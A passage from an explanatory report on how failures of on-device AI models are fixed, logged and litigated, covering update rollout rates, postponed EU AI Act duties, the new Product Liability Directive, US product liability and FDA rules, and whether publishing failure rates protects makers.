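| iOS 26, June 7, 2026 | 265 | 86% | 79% |
| Android 16, December 1, 2025 | 174 | Not given | 7.5% |

Among the newer iPhones, the share without iOS 26 halved about every 2.5 months at first and then about every four months. If iOS 26 had been the only fix for a fault, these phones would have had about as many failures by June as they would in 3.4 months with no fix, and 14 percent of them would still have had the fault. People may install a small fix faster than a major new version. But Apple counts only phones that used its app store on the day of the count, which leaves out phones that are always offline.

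AICore can update Gemini Nano without a new version of Android, so the Android figure does not mean that fixes to the model are slow. The figure matters more for faults in the operating system itself, such as a graphics driver that garbles numbers. AICore requires Android 14 or later, which only 44 percent of devices had, adding up the shares listed by NoypiGeeks. An app that serves the rest has to supply and fix its own model.

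An update can also bring new failures. Apple advises developers to retest their prompts whenever the model changes, and to keep separate prompts for each version if necessary. Developers cannot choose when the model changes, because that happens when the phone's owner installs an update. Apple's February 2026 version also adjusted the guardrails to block fewer harmless requests. This may let more harmful requests through, and Apple's notes don't state how often the guardrails block harmless requests or miss harmful ones.

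### European rules on logging and monitoring

The EU's AI Act puts most of its duties on high-risk systems. These include AI that screens job applicants and AI that serves as a safety component in products that need an outside assessment, such as many medical devices. Ordinary summaries and suggested replies are not high-risk. Providers of high-risk systems, meaning the companies that put them on the market, have three duties that bear on failures after release:

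- **Logging:** The system must be able to record events automatically, and the provider must keep any logs it controls for at least six months.
- **Monitoring:** The provider must collect and analyze data on the system's performance throughout its life.
- **Reporting:** The provider must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it, or 10 days if someone died.

The logging duty has a gap for on-device models, because the provider may not control a log that exists only on the owner's device. Businesses that use a high-risk system must keep the logs they control, but private users don't have to.

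None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The main dates are now:

| Rule | Date |
|---|---|
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of children, or of real people without consent | Applies from December 2, 2026 |
| New Product Liability Directive | Products placed on the market from December 9, 2026 |
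| Machinery Regulation | January 20, 2027 |
| Official guidance on monitoring plans | Due by September 2, 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring | December 2, 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 |
| Matching AI duties for machinery | By August 2, 2028 |

Systems sold before the rules start to apply to them have to comply only if their design changes significantly. If a maker sells one unit of a medical watch before August 2028, it can keep selling identical watches afterward without complying. This gives makers time to adjust, but it could also discourage them from replacing an old model with a much safer one, since a significant design change would make the full set of duties apply.

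The ban on sexual images applies to image generators on phones. It covers a system not designed to make such images if they are a foreseeable, reproducible result and the maker lacks reasonable safeguards. Safeguards are acceptable under the regulation's introductory notes if they "sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such images, so the ban does not require a failure rate of zero. Makers must also correct reported misuse, as far as is reasonable given how they released the system. If a model keeps no logs, its maker may learn of misuse only through these reports.

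#### Whether Apple's phone model is covered

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. The Decoder reports that AI Forensics considers Apple's phone model one of them and thinks that, because of its reach, it might pose "systemic risk," which carries extra duties.

A small on-device language model probably counts as a general-purpose AI model under the EU AI Act. The European Commission's guidelines generally include language models trained with more than 10²³ operations. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so a 3-billion-parameter model passes that threshold after about 5.6 trillion tokens, which is not unusual for a recent model. Such a model is less likely to be classified as posing systemic risk. The Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, a hundred times as many, although the Commission can also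 designate a model because of its reach.

Being covered by the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models would change little for users. Makers of these models have to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, but they do not have to publish a failure rate or log requests. For models on the EU market before August 2, 2025, makers have until August 2027 to comply. Apple's third-generation models came later, so they would not get this extra time if Apple offers them in the EU and they count as new models.

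#### Robots

The Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive, covers robots. If a machine's control system has "self-evolving" behavior, its safety-related decisions must be recorded and kept for a year, and it must be possible to correct the machine at all times. It is unclear whether "self-evolving" includes a model that learned its behavior in training but no longer changes. If it does not, these requirements would not apply to most robots with a vision-language-action model.

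The July amendment also exempted machinery from the AI Act's main duties. Instead, the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, including logging, monitoring and incident reporting. Until those apply, there may be about a year and a half when no rule clearly requires a new factory robot to record what its model did.

### The new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) lets people claim compensation for harm from a defective product without proving that the maker was careless. Unlike the 1985 directive it replaces, it explicitly covers software. It applies to products placed on the market after December 8, a date the Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* changed from December 9. A product is placed on the market when its maker first supplies it for sale in the EU, so a phone that reached a retailer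 on December 1 would fall under the old law even if a customer bought it at Christmas.

Claims are limited to death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to private property and loss of private data. A person can claim for a crushed hand or harm from a wrong medicine dose, but not for reputational damage from a false headline or money sent to the wrong account. National law may allow claims for those losses on other grounds.

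A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's labeling and foreseeable use. If its purpose is to prevent harm, they must also consider any failure to prevent it. This matters for force limits and crash detectors.

The directive also gives makers a reason to keep correcting their models. A maker can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. It loses that defense if the defect came from its software, or from the lack of an update needed for safety, while it still controlled the product, and being able to supply updates counts as control. Releasing a better version does not by itself prove that the old one was defective. An owner who carelessly ignored a safety update may receive less compensation.

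Several companies can be liable for the same injury. If a health app uses a phone maker's model, the injured person may be able to claim from both the app's developer and the phone maker, and neither can avoid liability by blaming the other. The directive exempts free and open-source software only if it is supplied outside a commercial activity.

### Lawsuits, recalls and medical devices in the United States

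American product liability is mostly state law. An injured person can argue that the design was defective, the warnings were inadequate or the maker was careless. Many states require proof that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. For an on-device model, the alternative might be a better guard, a confirmation screen or a hand-off to a server.

Courts have not settled whether a model's answer counts as a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims about the design of a chatbot app, but not about the ideas it expressed. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), an appeals court refused to treat the contents of a guidebook as a product after two people relied on it and ate poisonous mushrooms. If a phone gives a wrong medicine dose, a court could treat the answer either as part of a product or as ideas,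 but a robot that crushes a hand is clearly a product.

A recall can be carried out through a software update. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about 2 million cars because its Autopilot system did too little to keep drivers attentive, and it sent the fix over the air. A carmaker must report a safety defect within five working days of identifying it. Makers of consumer products must report within 24 hours of obtaining information that reasonably suggests a defect could create a substantial hazard. A measured failure rate could count as such information if the failures can injure people.

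The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software intended to diagnose or treat disease. The agency usually has to review a significant change before the maker can release it, but since December 2022 American law has let the agency approve planned changes in advance. The maker submits a plan that describes the changes, how it will test them, and their benefits and risks. For example, the maker of a blood pressure detector could plan to retrain it to miss fewer cases while keeping its false-alarm rate below 8 percent in a test on new people. If the FDA approves the plan and the new version passes the test, the maker can release it without another application.

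Advance approval of planned changes suits on-device models well, because fixes already take months to reach devices and would take longer if each had to wait for a review. The approval does not cover changes outside the plan, such as detecting a different disease. FDA clearance also does not usually prevent lawsuits, because the Supreme Court has given broad protection mainly to devices that went through the agency's strictest review.

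### Whether publishing a failure rate protects the maker

Suppose a health app carries the notice "1 in 200 answers gives a wrong dose," and a user takes a wrong dose and sues. The maker will argue that the user knew the risk, and the user will argue that the maker knew it too and sold the app anyway.

The maker's argument has some support. A clear warning affects how much safety people can expect under the European directive, and American drug makers often defend themselves by showing that they listed a side effect. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a radio host sued for defamation after ChatGPT falsely linked him to embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because the company had warned users about errors. The court also rejected the claim that knowing a model can make mistakes is enough to prove negligence.

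But a warning cannot reach everyone a model might harm. The journalist who received the false claim in *Walters* did not believe it, while a bystander injured by a robot has never seen its manual. The European directive also prevents a maker from using a contract to limit its liability to an injured person, so the terms of use cannot waive that liability.

A maker's knowledge of a defect can also greatly increase the damages it owes. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), a California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages over a fire in a Ford Pinto. Ford knew from its own crash tests that the fuel system was weak, and the possible fixes were cheap.

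American courts often judge carelessness by asking whether a precaution would have cost less than the harm it was likely to prevent. A known failure rate makes that calculation possible. If the health app gives 10 million answers about doses a year, 50,000 are wrong. If 1 in 1,000 of those causes an injury costing $100,000, the yearly harm is $5 million. A maker that left out a $2 million check that could have prevented most of that harm would have a weak defense, whatever its notice said.

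Choosing not to measure a model's failure rate is a poor legal strategy, at least in Europe, though some lawyers may advise it. The EU's product liability directive excuses a maker if nobody could have discovered the defect, judged by the objective state of scientific knowledge rather than by what the maker knew. Any maker can send 3,000 requests to its own model, so it could have discovered a defect that such a test would reveal. EU countries can also remove this defence in some circumstances.

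Publishing a failure rate protects a maker best if users see a specific number in time to act on it, as with the published rates for the Apple Watch's blood pressure alerts. It offers little protection if the maker could have prevented the failure cheaply or if the failure harmed someone other than the user. The published rate must also be accurate. In 2025, the Federal Trade Commission acted against the company Workado for advertising its detector of AI-written text as 98 percent accurate when it had scored 53 percent in a test.

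Lawmakers could encourage disclosure by barring plaintiffs from using a published failure rate as proof of carelessness. American courts already apply a similar rule to repairs, under which plaintiffs generally cannot use a fix made after an injury to prove that the product was defective. Barring published rates would deprive injured people of useful evidence, so it might be better to adopt a narrower rule that protects the published rate but not internal documents about fixes the maker rejected.

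### Proving a fault when no log exists

An injured person normally has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. Without a log, they may be unable to show what the model's output was. Their best first step is to keep the device and stop it from updating, because an update would replace the model. They can then repeat the request. A model that always picks the most probable token will usually give the same answer on the same device. If the model picks tokens partly at random, an expert could repeat the request 100 times and count the failures.

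A model's known failure rate may be evidence that it caused a particular harm. Suppose the model gives a wrong dose in 2 percent of answers and users misread a correct answer 0.5 percent of the time. When someone takes a wrong dose after asking the app, the model was the cause in about 80 percent of cases. If the model's failure rate were 0.1 percent, the figure would be only 17 percent. Civil courts often ask whether a claim is more likely than not to be true, so the rate could decide the case, although many courts are reluctant to rely on statistics alone. People harmed by a safer model may therefore find it harder to prove their case.

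The European Union's directive also lets a court order the maker to disclose relevant evidence it holds, such as test results and complaints, if the claim is plausible. If the maker refuses, the court must presume a defect. A maker cannot disclose a log that never existed, so the lack of one does not trigger this presumption. But if safety law required the machine to keep a log to protect against the kind of injury the claimant suffered, its absence could count as a breach, and the court would then have to presume a defect. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes either one excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely.

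Makers can try to rebut these presumptions. They may object, however, that a company that kept no log in order to protect privacy would have no evidence to use, and would have to pay for users' own mistakes. This is a real drawback, but the maker chose the design, and an encrypted log under the owner's control would have given both sides the evidence without sending it to a server.

American law has no general equivalent of these presumptions. Plaintiffs can demand a company's documents, and courts can punish a company for destroying evidence, but they usually can't punish it for failing to create evidence. In August 2025, a Miami jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a fatal 2019 crash that involved Autopilot. An expert for the plaintiffs had recovered crash data from the car's computer after Tesla said it could not find the data.
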